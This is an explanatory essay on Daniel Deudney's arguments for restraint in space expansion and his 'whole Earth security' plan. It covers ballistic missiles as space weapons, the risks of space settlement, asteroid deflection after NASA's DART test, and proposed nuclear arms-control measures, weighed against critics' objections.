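# Daniel Deudney's proposals for restraint in space and whole Earth security

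## Why does Deudney want restraint in space?

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wants restraint in space because he thinks spreading human life across the solar system would make human extinction more likely. He makes this argument in his book *Dark Skies*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020. Near the end of the book, in a passage quoted in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan 2024), he judges ambitious expansion undesirable "for at least several centuries". *Dark Skies* extends to space the concern of his earlier book *Bounding Power* (2007), a study of how a political order can escape both anarchy and despotism. Scholars of international relations know him mainly for that earlier book, which shared the International Studies Association's Book of the Decade award. Deudney has written about nuclear weapons, the environment and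 outer space since the early 1980s. Before his academic career he worked on energy and environment legislation in the US Senate, and then at the Worldwatch Institute, a Washington research group that published his first plan for restraining the superpowers' weapons in 1983.

Deudney is more interested in whether anyone should want cheaper rockets or people living on Mars than in whether these things are feasible, which is the focus of much of the public debate. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, an interview given while he was working on the book, Deudney (2016) compared cheaper access to space with cheaper uranium enrichment, a technical advance that brings something harmful closer. He calls the outlook he opposes "space expansionism". On a podcast featured in Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space*, he described it as a roughly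 century-old body of thought which holds that humans can and should go into space and will benefit greatly from doing so.

### Three programs for space

Deudney sorts the plans of space expansionists into three programs and attaches each to the people who gave it its best-known form.

Deudney associates military expansion in space with Wernher von Braun, the engineer who built rockets for Nazi Germany and then for the United States. In 1952, von Braun proposed in the magazine *Collier's* a space station that would circle the Earth every two hours, monitor every country for preparations for war and carry nuclear missiles to enforce the peace. He urged Americans to build it before the Soviet Union did. According to *In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021), Deudney's category of military expansion includes ballistic missiles, satellites that make armies more effective, anti-satellite weapons,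 orbiting battle stations, and controlling near-Earth space in order to control the planet.

Habitat expansion is associated with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer who called the Earth a cradle that humanity could not live in forever. It includes colonies on other planets, large habitats in orbit, asteroid mining, structures that would collect solar energy for the Earth and, eventually, the redesign of human beings to suit their new surroundings. Its advocates hope it will relieve shortages on Earth and provide a refuge if the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and many also expect it to bring more freedom.

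The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and the American astronomer Carl Sagan championed the planetary security program. It aims to benefit Earth through arms control, satellites that monitor the environment, joint scientific missions, and protection against asteroids. Sagan favored visiting other worlds but not settling them yet.

Deudney rejects most of what von Braun and Tsiolkovsky stood for and, according to the reviewer in The New Atlantis, favours something very close to the program of Clarke and Sagan. The reviewer in Boston Review describes only two camps and puts von Braun and Tsiolkovsky together in one. That pairing makes some sense, since Deudney expects settlers to take military rivalry with them, but it obscures his separate arguments against each. Deudney does not oppose space flight. George Perkovich, in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Inflection Point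 for Space* (2022), quotes Deudney's own label for his position, an "Earth-centered pro-space agenda", and Deudney would expand robotic science and Earth observation.

### Are ballistic missiles space weapons?

Deudney's case against the military space program depends on classifying intercontinental ballistic missiles as space weapons. Such a missile fires its engines for a few minutes and then coasts along an arc towards its target. *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review in Law & Liberty, explains that the missile spends most of its flight in space, which is how it attains its speed. It can reach another continent in under half an hour. Deudney therefore calls it "the quintessential space weapon" and counts the missile forces as the largest space program to date, though the public does not recognise them as one.

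Deudney also argues that missiles raise the risk of war. When warheads can arrive within minutes, leaders have almost no time to check whether a warning is real, and in a crisis each side has reason to fear that the other will fire first. If missiles are counted as part of the history of the space age, that history looks much worse. In a passage that Milligan quotes, Deudney writes that the "single most consequential impact of actual space activities" has been to make nuclear war more likely. By the same accounting, the treaties that limited missiles are the most successful space program anyone has run.

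Al Globus of the National Space Society, an American group that promotes settlement, objects in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*. He writes that holding space settlement responsible for the missile is "a little like attributing tank warfare to the automotive industry." He argues that the American space program stopped relying on military missiles after its first launchers, and that civilian work contributed little to missile building. He adds that commerce now dominates space, comparing a world space economy of $383.5 billion in 2017 with a NASA budget of about $19.6 billion. That comparison leaves out military budgets, which are the ones Deudney has in mind. Bleddyn Bowen, a British scholar of space warfare, is friendlier to the book but also dislikes the label. He grants that it is logical, but points out that nobody calls archery air power even though arrows fly through the air.

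Early space rockets were much closer to missiles than family cars ever were to tanks, so the early history supports Deudney more than the comparison with cars suggests. McKenna recounts that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 in October 1957 on an early version of its R-7 intercontinental missile, and that John Glenn went into orbit in February 1962 on an Atlas rocket almost identical to those in the American missile force. President Eisenhower connected missiles and space before Deudney did, when he proposed to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, in January 1958 that they ban intercontinental missiles in space.

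International law has set narrower limits. The Outer Space Treaty, which came into force in October 1967, lets every state explore space but bars them all from claiming territory there, according to the summary in *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a page by the United Nations' space office, UNOOSA. It also forbids states to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon and other celestial bodies, reserves those bodies for peaceful purposes, and makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space. A nuclear missile that only passes through space on its way to a target breaks none of these rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. If Deudney's classification is right, the treaty does not prohibit the most dangerous space weapon.

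Deudney's claim about risk matters more than the label, and the critics have stronger objections to it. Bowen notes that states can fight a nuclear war without intercontinental missiles, and that satellites have also steadied relations between nuclear powers by giving early warning of launches and letting each side verify what the other has built. Perkovich, in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks Deudney neglects the possibility that nuclear deterrence has reduced conflict among the major powers. The claim about speed survives these objections. A bomber takes hours to arrive and its commanders can call it back, while a ballistic missile arrives much sooner and can't be recalled, because it travels through space. This is a good reason to worry about missiles, but it falls well short of showing that space activity as a whole has been harmful, and it has no bearing on whether a town on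 Mars would be dangerous.

### From settlement to war and despotism

Deudney has a separate argument for restraint in settling space, which starts from the distance between settlements. People on Mars, on asteroids and in orbiting habitats would form what he calls a "solar archipelago", a group of scattered worlds much like the Earth's separate regions before the last five centuries of globalization joined them. No government would have authority over all these worlds. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. It also exists between states, where nobody can reliably settle disputes or enforce promises, so each state has to provide for its own defence.

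Deudney thinks the worlds are unlikely to federate, and likens the prospect to the failed attempts in the late nineteenth century to bind Britain and its settler colonies into an imperial federation. The example is odd, given how peaceful those relationships were. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023) finds nothing frightening in the later relations of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and counts only about eleven years of war in four centuries of mostly cooperative dealings between Britain and its colonies.

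One reason Deudney expects worse in space is that settlers would stop resembling the people they left. Populations that live apart in different environments diverge, first in culture and eventually in biology. Genetic engineering could make the biological change quick, and many space expansionists look forward to it. As Deudney describes it, their goal is a solar system with several intelligent species, all with very advanced technology. Whatever restraint people now feel towards fellow humans would weaken, as would the fear of being killed by one's own weapons. Anyone who releases a germ capable of killing all humans risks dying of it, but an attacker whose biology has diverged from the victim's would not face that danger.

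Bayesian Investor replies that this last possibility is nothing new, given what smallpox did to the peoples of the Americas, and that the risk depends mostly on how fast defences improve. The point about defences is fair, but the smallpox example rather helps Deudney's case, because it shows how much harm a difference in immunity can do within a single species. Globus objects to the timing, arguing that new species take a very long time to form and that if engineers do produce altered humans, they will probably do it on Earth well before any large space settlement exists.

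If war came anyway, gravity would put the Earth at a disadvantage. As the reviewer in Boston Review explains, a rocket has to reach about 25,000 miles per hour to escape the Earth's gravity, whereas an attacker on the Moon, an asteroid or Mars could send weapons down much more easily. Such an attacker might even redirect an asteroid toward the Earth. Deudney expects an "extremely offense dominant" system, in which it is easier to damage others than to protect oneself. He thinks the civilian technologies that settlement requires could be far more destructive than nuclear weapons.

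Globus observes that distance would also help the Earth's defenders, because a force from the outer solar system could take years to arrive and they would see it coming. He also doubts that Deudney's geopolitics applies well in space. The theory was developed on Earth, where France and Germany always share a border, but the distance between the Earth and Mars varies from 54.6 million to 401 million kilometres. Globus complains, with some justice, that Deudney never shows how the theory should change to allow for this.

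Deudney's last argument is that expanding into space would endanger liberty, whereas space expansionists often see other worlds as insurance against tyranny on Earth. No human enemy now exists beyond Earth, so no outside threat pushes its states to merge into a single armed power. Rival worlds would be such a threat, and "Earthians", as Deudney calls them, would have to act as one and build massive armaments around their planet, under a world government that he expects to be steeply hierarchical. He sees two shorter routes to the same result, neither of which requires settling other worlds. One state could station enough weapons in orbit to dominate all the others. Or governments could build vast orbital structures to supply energy or cool the climate, and whoever ran them would hold a weapon that could reach the whole planet.

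Deudney also doesn't expect the settlers to be free. "Ships are never governed as democracies," he writes, and a sealed habitat is a kind of ship, in which a few people control everyone's air and water. Bayesian Investor answers that the pirate ships of the eighteenth century were democratic. This is a counterexample to "never", though pirates could at least go ashore. Bowen, who thinks Deudney is too pessimistic about extinction, finds the potential for tyranny in space "all too plausible". The evidence that outside threats would make Earth itself despotic is weaker. Globus points out that the states that turned totalitarian in the twentieth century faced no significantly greater outside threat than Britain, France or Switzerland, which did not. His comparison is rough, but it suggests that an external enemy is a poor predictor of despotism.

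In the tenth chapter, Deudney groups the dangers of space settlement into six categories and grades the severity of each. Globus reports them in The Space Review as follows.

| Deudney's term | The danger | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geopolitical malefic | Strong tendencies towards wars between worlds and between species | Catastrophic |
| Natural threat amplification | Deliberate use of asteroids as weapons | Catastrophic |
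| Restraint reversal | States abandon the Outer Space Treaty and limits on nuclear and other dangerous technologies | Serious |
| Hierarchy enablement | Threats from nearby space push the Earth towards totalitarian world government | Serious |
| Alien generation | Humanity splits into different species as it spreads | Existential |
| Monster multiplication | Settlers unknowingly set off disasters that nobody foresaw | Existential |

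Deudney also warns of restraint reversal and monster multiplication. Restraint reversal means that governments under military pressure from settlements would be less willing to keep their existing limits on weapons, or to agree on new limits for technologies such as artificial superintelligence. Monster multiplication means that with many more groups trying out new technologies and new ways of living, one of them would be more likely to create a threat nobody knew about.

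The reviewer in Law & Liberty describes all six threats as existential, but according to Globus, Deudney uses that word for only two, the splitting of the species and monster multiplication. These two are the hardest to examine. The splitting of the species may be very far off. Globus concedes the point about monster multiplication but remarks that one could have raised it when people first chipped flint into arrowheads. Deudney also grades only how bad each outcome would be and assigns no probabilities, an omission that Globus counts among the book's general faults.

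Deudney gives no dates either. The reviewer in The New Atlantis notes that English colonists in America took some 150 years to rebel, and that settlers on Mars, who would have a far harder start, might take two or three times as long. That would leave people a good deal of time to adjust. Deudney's reply is that large-scale expansion will be very difficult to stop once it starts. Perkovich quotes his comparison of a Mars colony to "the first cancer cell that appears in a human body", which is dangerous because of what it will grow into.

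## Which space activities would he give up, and which would he keep?

Deudney groups his recommendations under three verbs: reverse, regulate and relinquish. Relinquishing an activity means forgoing it completely, while regulating it means allowing it under rules. Deudney writes on page 367 of *Dark Skies*, in a line Milligan quotes, that avoiding disaster now means working out what to leave undone and "then making sure it is not done." Milligan thinks relinquishing is the most important of the three in the book. The categories sometimes overlap. Ballistic missiles already exist, so dismantling them sounds like a reversal, but the reviewer in Law & Liberty counts them among the things Deudney wants states to relinquish.

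Reviewers of the book report these positions:

| Activity | What Deudney proposes | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settling Mars and asteroids | Give up | Law & Liberty |
| Very large structures in Earth orbit | Give up | Issues in Science and Technology |
| Ballistic missiles that carry nuclear weapons | Give up | Issues in Science and Technology |
| Orbiting weapons for attacking satellites | Prevent | Issues in Science and Technology |
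| Changing the orbits of asteroids | Regulate: no single government or company may do it | Milligan |
| Satellites that monitor the Earth | Expand | Issues in Science and Technology |
| Robotic probes, and research on the International Space Station | Expand | Law & Liberty |
| Removing debris from orbit | Do jointly | McKenna |
| Lunar bases and missions to Mars | Do jointly | McKenna |
| The Outer Space Treaty | Strengthen and extend | McKenna |

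The limits on missiles and anti-satellite weapons are part of his wider plan for arms control. He rejects large orbital structures partly because, as Perkovich reports in Issues in Science and Technology, he sees no reason to expect them to solve the Earth's energy and environmental problems at a reasonable cost. The reviewer in The New Atlantis raises the possibility that governments fail to control global warming and structures that cool the Earth from space become the last hope. Having given them up would then be harmful, because nobody could build them quickly from nothing.

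The joint missions to the Moon and Mars fit awkwardly with the ban on settlement. Deudney values them because he thinks shared projects, such as the International Space Station, can calm relations between rivals. Bowen doubts this, arguing that cooperation in space tends to follow politics on Earth. The Apollo–Soyuz mission grew out of an existing détente between the superpowers, and American cooperation with China in space collapsed after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. The missions also pose a practical problem, because a ship that can carry an international crew to Mars can carry settlers too. Deudney fears what a small base might grow into, so a rule against settlement would have to define the size, or the degree of independence from Earth, at which a base becomes a colony.

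Asteroid mining is another borderline case. Deudney treats it as part of habitat expansion, and in *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (2023) he warns against a "competitive resource scramble" for the asteroids. But his rule on asteroids concerns changing their orbits. Globus, in *The Space Review*, expects miners to send a factory to the asteroid and ship home only the refined products, which would not require changing its orbit.

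Deudney would keep the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and build on it. According to Law & Liberty, he wants it to prohibit a wider range of military activities. In the 2023 essay he also asks for stronger "common heritage of mankind" provisions. That phrase comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which few states have joined; the Outer Space Treaty instead calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us*, doubt that the existing legal framework can adapt enough to cope with the new era in space "without breaking altogether". Their doubt supports Deudney's view that the treaty needs strengthening, but also suggests that it is a weaker foundation than he would like.

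### How long would the restraint last?

The restraint Deudney proposes on expansion is temporary, though he sets only a loose limit of "at least several centuries" (p. 381). He accepts that "in the very long term, humanity must leave the Earth to survive" (p. 364).

Cody Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, writes that Deudney does not address the worry that humanity will eventually go extinct if it stays on Earth forever. One of Fenwick's three guesses at why, that leaving becomes sensible near the end of the Earth's habitable life, is close to Deudney's actual view. According to the reviewer in Boston Review, Deudney reckons that humanity has a few hundred million years to prepare for the death of the Sun. Waiting 500 years would use about two millionths of that time.

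The length of the wait depends on politics. In a passage quoted in Law & Liberty, Deudney says expansion will be dangerous at least until humanity regulates nuclear weapons effectively and stops wrecking the planet's life support. "Several centuries" looks like a guess at how long this will take. If it never happens, the restraint is permanent, and Fenwick notes that Deudney comes close to saying that leaving Earth could never be safe.

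Globus objects that waiting centuries to settle space is dangerous, because a nuclear war, a supervolcano or a runaway technology could kill everyone on Earth in the meantime and leave nobody elsewhere to repopulate it. The delay would add to the risk of extinction, but not soon. Globus himself expects the first settlement to be many decades away, and a settlement would protect the species only once it could survive without supplies from Earth.

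### Keeping the Earth habitable

In the meantime, Deudney's advice, as quoted by Perkovich, is to "stay home" and "bring our planet into better order". According to Boston Review, he calls this outlook "Cautious Soterianism", after Soteria, the Greek goddess of safety. He doubts that a species that keeps wrecking the ecosystems it inherited could create flourishing new ones on Mars from scratch.

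Deudney counts working in orbit as staying home. On page 80, which Milligan quotes, he describes going into orbit as leaving one part of the planet and entering another, so a satellite that monitors the ice caps is still working on Earth. Such satellites can also monitor compliance with arms-control treaties. Crawford (2022) adds in *Brightening the Skies* that Deudney wants space science greatly expanded and hopes images of the whole Earth will strengthen people's sense of belonging to one planet. Crawford, a planetary scientist who supports space settlement, agrees with this entire part of the program.

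Milligan thinks planetary science needs far more infrastructure in space than Deudney's restraint would allow. He complains that Deudney thinks of legitimate planetary science mainly as satellites observing the Earth, with "a few extras". Milligan argues that to understand a changing climate, scientists also need to study how polar ice forms on the Moon and Mars, how ocean worlds behave, and how atmospheres work in general. He says that people recognised the greenhouse effect on the Earth because they had already found it on Venus, and that James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia theory of the Earth as a self-regulating system, began as a researcher on Mars and Venus.

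The historical evidence is weaker than Milligan suggests. Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, more than sixty years before a spacecraft reached Venus. Deudney would also keep sending robotic spacecraft like those that later studied Venus. Milligan's argument about money and equipment is stronger. He points out that a robust science program tends to come with commercial and military infrastructure, and that scientists benefit when other customers pay for rockets and communications. Deudney would remove some of those customers, so governments would have to pay more for the same science. But Milligan gives no example of a climate question that only settlers or heavy industry in space could answer.

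### What DART did

Redirecting asteroids is the most difficult case for Deudney, because the technique that could save the Earth from an impact could also cause one. NASA first tested the technique on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft, about 1.3 metres on a side, hit the asteroid Dimorphos at about 22,000 kilometres per hour. Dimorphos is about 160 metres across and circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) reports that the impact shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by 33.240 minutes, with an uncertainty of 0.024 minutes.

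The asteroid received momentum from the spacecraft and from the recoil of debris thrown backwards by the collision. *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026) puts the resulting change in its speed along its orbit at −2.7 millimetres per second. If a lone asteroid on course for the Earth slowed by that amount, it would drop into a slightly smaller and quicker orbit, and would get roughly 250 kilometres further ahead of its old schedule each year. Since the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, a defender with one such spacecraft would need decades of warning.

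How much damage could a body like Dimorphos do? *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) cites a density of 1,540 kilograms per cubic metre, give or take 220. A sphere 160 metres across has a volume of about 2.14 million cubic metres, which gives a mass of about 3.3 billion kilograms. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so at 20 kilometres per second, a plausible speed for an asteroid striking the Earth, the energy would be:

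½ × (3.3 × 10⁹ kg) × (2 × 10⁴ m/s)² ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁷ joules

A megaton of TNT is 4.184 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the impact would release about 160 megatons. The uncertainty in the density alone gives a range of 135 to 180 megatons. An older mass estimate of 4.3 billion kilograms would give just over 200.

For comparison, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested released 50 megatons, and the object that flattened a remote part of Siberia in the 1908 Tunguska event released 15 to 30. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis for philanthropists that draws on tables in *Dark Skies*, gives these figures. It also gives 13,000 megatons for all nuclear weapons since 1945, about eighty times the energy of a Dimorphos impact. Shortly before the test, Deudney wrote in Open Forum's *Planet wars* that success would demonstrate "a destructive capability vastly exceeding that of nuclear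 weapons," which is wrong for an asteroid the size of the one DART moved.

The same analysis lists 4 million megatons for asteroids between 100 and 300 metres across. That must be a total for the whole class, since a single 300-metre asteroid as dense as Dimorphos would release about 1,000 megatons. Deudney's claim holds for much larger bodies. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons, but nobody has yet moved anything nearly as heavy.

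### A consortium for asteroids

Deudney would keep asteroid redirection, because sooner or later something large will be on course for the Earth, but he doesn't want any single state to control it. In Open Forum he proposes a consortium of leading states with the sole legal authority to map asteroids and change their orbits. Officers from the member states' armed forces would run it, rather than a separate body of international civil servants. He expects the members' suspicion of one another to stop the consortium from growing into a world government. Private companies would be excluded; Deudney compares letting them develop the technology to letting private firms develop the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. In his later essay he adds that all the leading spacefaring states should conduct tests together.

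Practice in late 2026 falls short of Deudney's proposal, which is meant for rivals. The European Space Agency's Hera mission, which is examining the results of the American DART test, is cooperation between allies. The spacecraft has reached Didymos and Dimorphos, and ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids* places it 25 to 30 kilometres from the pair. ESA's *Watch live* scheduled the release of its first close-up images of Dimorphos for 25 November. Hera's measurements should narrow the uncertainty about the asteroid's mass.

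The consortium is his answer to a problem that Carl Sagan and his student Stephen Ostro called the "deflection dilemma". They argued that people would be more likely to misuse the technology for deflecting asteroids than to need it against a natural impact. A deflection system makes people safer only if the yearly chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophic impact is smaller than the yearly chance of a natural one that it would prevent. For the largest asteroids, the natural chance is tiny. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, and if that gap is any guide, misuse on the same scale would have to be rarer than once in 66 million years. Sagan and Ostro therefore urged delay in testing and deploying the technology, and even in surveying the asteroids. According to The New Atlantis, Sagan would have waited for a world government.

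Deudney wants to reduce *m* without waiting that long. His position is easier to defend for smaller asteroids, where *n* is much larger. He cites an estimate of 300,000 Tunguska-sized bodies in the inner solar system, almost all undiscovered. A body of that size hit the Earth little more than a century ago.

McKenna doubts that a consortium would reduce *m* by much. Deudney would have each state promise not to redirect asteroids without the others, but McKenna replies that such a promise would not guarantee against defection, especially in a crisis. He also finds it hard to square Deudney's wish to restrict new weapons with the development of deflection technology, which Deudney himself warns could become "the most powerful weapon of mass destruction ever devised". Deudney admits that if the consortium broke up, several states would be left with the capability. Under his staffing plan, officers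 on loan from national forces would take their training home with them, which makes a world government less likely but defection easier.

The consortium could also abuse its power without breaking up. The reviewer in The New Atlantis imagines a military organisation that becomes convinced of its own righteousness, or loses patience with civilian governments, and uses its monopoly as leverage. He thinks the difficulty of getting countries to agree would give some protection. But that difficulty could be deadly if an asteroid were approaching, since the law would forbid any member to act alone.

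Founders Pledge questions whether there is much misuse to prevent. An asteroid is a poor weapon for most purposes because it destroys indiscriminately, works only once, is hard to hide and takes a long time to arrive. The analysis quotes a RAND study which found that, even at best, months would pass between the decision to attack and the impact. In that time the victim could deflect the asteroid, which is easier than aiming it at the Earth because any path that misses will do. Globus also notes that an asteroid arriving a few minutes early or late would miss. Any state able to redirect one could build simpler weapons of mass destruction for less.

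Some earlier enthusiasts saw the slowness as a strength. Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, who proposed a "planetoid bomb" in 1964, thought it would make an ideal deterrent because no enemy would fear a surprise attack. They also thought an attacker might escape retaliation by passing the impact off as a natural disaster. These two advantages conflict, since a weapon deters only if the enemy knows about it. Good tracking would also expose the disguise, but Deudney's plan may make tracking less reliable. Globus recommends several independent tracking operations, so that a spy inside one of them could not conceal an altered orbit. If the consortium alone could map asteroids, nobody outside it could check its work.

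By 2023 Deudney had conceded much of this. He wrote that the military appeal of large asteroids to rivals on the Earth is "probably quite low", because the damage to the climate and the biosphere would make such an attack a form of suicide. A smaller asteroid, the size of Dimorphos, could devastate a region without ruining the attacker's own country, but a nuclear missile is cheaper, faster and more accurate. For these reasons, states on the Earth have little reason to use asteroids of any size. A ruler or a cult bent on killing everyone might still want one, though Founders Pledge thinks a biological weapon would be far easier to obtain.

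Deudney now considers an attack most plausible once independent settlements exist on Mars or among the asteroids, where people could bombard the Earth without harming their own world. If states give up settlement, as he wants, these attackers would never exist, and the consortium would not be needed as a safeguard against them. If settlement goes ahead, the consortium, an agreement among governments on the Earth, would do little to restrain settlers who might never have joined it and who might routinely move asteroids for a living.

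The concession leaves a more modest case for joint control that does not depend on anyone wanting to use an asteroid as a weapon. A partly successful deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another, and the second country would want a say before anyone tried it. Deudney also observes that planetary defence has been slow and short of money, and that a single destructive asteroid impact could quickly change this. States would find it easier to agree on shared control now, while none has much capability to give up, than in the rush after an impact. An agreement to consult and test together would serve these purposes without a ban on private mapping or a legal monopoly on planetary defence.

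## What is whole Earth security, and how would it work?

Whole Earth security is Deudney's plan for states to restrain their most destructive weapons together while staying independent in other matters. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, a 2024 book chapter by Deudney, gives a recent account of it. States would neutralise the realms outside anyone's territory, such as the oceans and orbital space, so that nobody could use them to dominate others. They would also jointly regulate every stage from scientific discovery to weapons deployment. Realist scholars often compare states to billiard balls, which survive collisions. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made states as fragile as eggs, which need a carton to protect them more than they need to be bigger.

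Deudney has worked on the idea for four decades. In *Whole Earth Security* (1983), he argued that advances in the technology of war, from ocean-going ships to nuclear weapons, had made people less secure. He also described a "transparency revolution", in which the superpowers had covered the planet with satellites, seismic sensors and underwater microphones, making each side's weapons easier for the other to find. If an attacker can find every weapon, its victim may have nothing left to retaliate with. Submarines were the main exception, because seawater blocks light and most radio waves, but in a 2016 interview Deudney saw growing signs that better computers and cheap underwater drones were ending that exception. He also worried in 1983 that as weapons got faster, governments would let machines decide when to fire, so that a malfunction could start a war.

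Deudney proposed using the same sensors to check that states were keeping their agreements. The reviewer in RAIN (1984), an American magazine, noted that this depended on keeping weapons out of space so that the satellites could operate. *Dark Skies* later put ballistic missiles at the centre of the plan.

The 2024 chapter returns to nuclear weapons and sets out a school of thought that Deudney calls "nuclear one-worldism". Its members believe nuclear weapons have changed the world so much that separate states can no longer keep anyone safe. They want a different political order, whereas most military planners treat the bomb as one more weapon and most supporters of arms control want to make deterrence more stable. Deudney writes that he is summarising this school, not trying to prove it right, so the chapter has many proposals and few answers to critics.

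### Why a nuclear attack could be suicide without retaliation

Deterrence rests on the threat that a victim will strike back. Deudney argues that a large nuclear attack would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because of its effects on the atmosphere.

In the 1970s scientists found that nuclear explosions and the fires they start would send nitrogen oxides and soot into the upper atmosphere. These would probably destroy much of the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Deudney lists the consequences as blindness throughout the animal kingdom, the death of microorganisms at the base of the ocean food chain, and far more cancer. In the 1980s scientists calculated that smoke from many burning cities would also block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Temperatures in continental interiors would fall for at least several years, and food production would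 collapse. Deudney calls this "self-assured destruction". He notes that the American military had paid for much of the research to help it fight better.

The argument is much weaker for a small war. The smoke comes from burning cities, so a few weapons, or weapons aimed at remote missile silos, would produce far less of it. A government planning a limited strike could decide that it had nothing to fear from the strike's effect on the climate.

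Deudney argues that a nuclear war can start without anyone choosing suicide. This is his answer to supporters of deterrence who might find the science reassuring because nobody should want to start a war that would kill the attacker. He points to new evidence that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came closer to nuclear use than people had thought, to accidents with weapons and their control systems, and to how badly people reason under pressure. He also fears that a cult or a criminal gang will get a bomb. Making the consequences of war more frightening does little to reduce these dangers, so he wants to make the weapons themselves harder to use quickly.

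Deudney also hopes that shared danger will help people identify with the Earth as a whole. The realist scholar Hans Morgenthau thought that a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt for the world something like what they feel for their nation. Deudney's plan requires less, since nobody would have to give their whole loyalty to a new state, but voters would still need a reason to keep the restraints when a rival looked threatening. His best example of such a shift is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, when official doctrine changed from serving the interests of the working class to serving those of the human species. Russia's conduct since then suggests that an identity introduced by a country's leaders can fade quickly.

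### The four groups of measures

Deudney's first concern is fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium needed to build a nuclear weapon. He estimates that the world's stock would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium. Under his proposal, states would draw up a full inventory, stop making plutonium and cut back uranium enrichment, then shrink the stock and dismantle every deployed weapon.

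What remained would form a "recessed deterrent". Each nuclear state would keep the means to rebuild its weapons in isolated, heavily hardened sites with their own air and missile defences. All member states would have similar sites and would monitor each other's sites. A government that wanted to use a nuclear weapon would first have to build one while its rivals watched. Deudney prefers this to giving the last weapons to a global force, or to destroying or burying all the nuclear material, because he expects nuclear states to resist those options.

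The obvious danger is a race to rebuild weapons, since in a crisis each side would have a reason to start first, much as each now has a reason to fire first. Hardened sites reduce the reward for winning the race, because the winner could not easily destroy the other side's sites before they caught up. Hidden material is a harder problem. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, so a small error in a national inventory could conceal enough for several bombs.

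Controls on material do nothing about weapons that nobody has invented yet, so Deudney would also restrain research. He counts test bans among the most effective arms control measures. States would publish the results of their weapons tests or, better, test only in cooperation with all other states. He would also revive the "open labs" proposal of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, under which governments would open their weapons research to one another. His model is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which keeps the continent free of weapons, keeps scientific research there open and lets members inspect one another's bases at short notice. He would apply the same rules to exploring the Moon and Mars.

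Antarctica was an easy case because states had few weapons there to give up and little to hide. This makes it a good model for the Moon but a poor one for weapons laboratories, and Deudney admits that opening the laboratories would be radical. Openness also conflicts with his fear of cults and gangs, who could read published test results as easily as any government. Letting in foreign inspectors without publishing their findings would reduce this risk, but it would be less open than what he describes.

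Deudney calls the present arrangements for ordering a nuclear attack "despotic" and would require more than one authority to agree to a launch. In *Bounding Power* he had suggested that a global agency might hold part of the launch codes and release them only under agreed conditions. States would write matching limits into their own constitutions, without creating a central enforcer. They would also remove some of their leaders' legal immunity and set up courts with universal jurisdiction, so that leaders who broke the rules could face a criminal trial.

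These safeguards need time, since nobody can consult several authorities properly in the half hour that a missile takes to arrive. Deudney therefore introduces them only after states have separated nuclear weapons from fast delivery systems. Criminal liability would be hard to enforce without a world police force, because arresting a leader would usually depend on that leader's own police. The threat would most deter people who expected to lose power.

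The last group of measures is education and ceremony. People forget about nuclear weapons because they never see them, so schools in every member state would teach what the weapons do, and leaders would meet regularly to swear loyalty to the agreement. Deudney also suggests that members might occasionally explode a weapon in a remote place, with the officials responsible for nuclear weapons sitting as close as safety allows, though this would need an exception to his own controls on testing. The teaching and the oaths would be much easier to start, because states without nuclear weapons could adopt them at once and then press the nuclear states to join.

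### How would the plan slow down an attack?

Most nuclear arms control has limited the vehicles that carry warheads, and Deudney concludes that states should look again at "zero ballistic missiles", the abolition of long-range ballistic missiles. He overstates how much faster transport became between the railway and the missile, putting the increase at some four orders of magnitude. An express train at 100 kilometres per hour and an intercontinental missile at about 25,000 differ by a factor of 250. Even so, over 8,000 kilometres a missile arrives more than eight hours before a bomber flying at 900 kilometres per hour.

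According to McKenna, Deudney expects abolishing ballistic missiles to reduce the fear of a first strike, ease the pressure to escalate in a crisis and make missile defences obsolete. But he gives the proposal only one sentence in 2024, which isn't enough. Many ballistic missiles are on submarines, and these are the weapons most likely to survive an attack. If states gave them up and relied on bombers, they would have to protect a few airfields or keep aircraft in the air.

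Newer weapons would complicate the ban too. Deaile's *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article for the US Air Force's Air University, describes two kinds of hypersonic weapon, both faster than about 3,800 miles per hour. Glide vehicles usually launch on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere, so abolishing the missile would ground most of them. The ban would not cover hypersonic cruise missiles, which have air-breathing engines. If someone built one with enough range, it could cover 5,000 miles in about 80 minutes. Space launchers, which are closely related to missiles, would also remain.

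Limits on anti-satellite weapons would protect the warning time that leaders already have. Satellites detect a missile launch almost immediately, while ground radars pick up the missile only later in its flight. An attacker that destroyed the satellites would leave its victim less time to decide, and a leader whose satellites suddenly failed might think an attack had begun. Deudney cites as a precedent the first US–Soviet strategic arms agreement, signed in 1972, which forbade each side to interfere with the other's means of verification.

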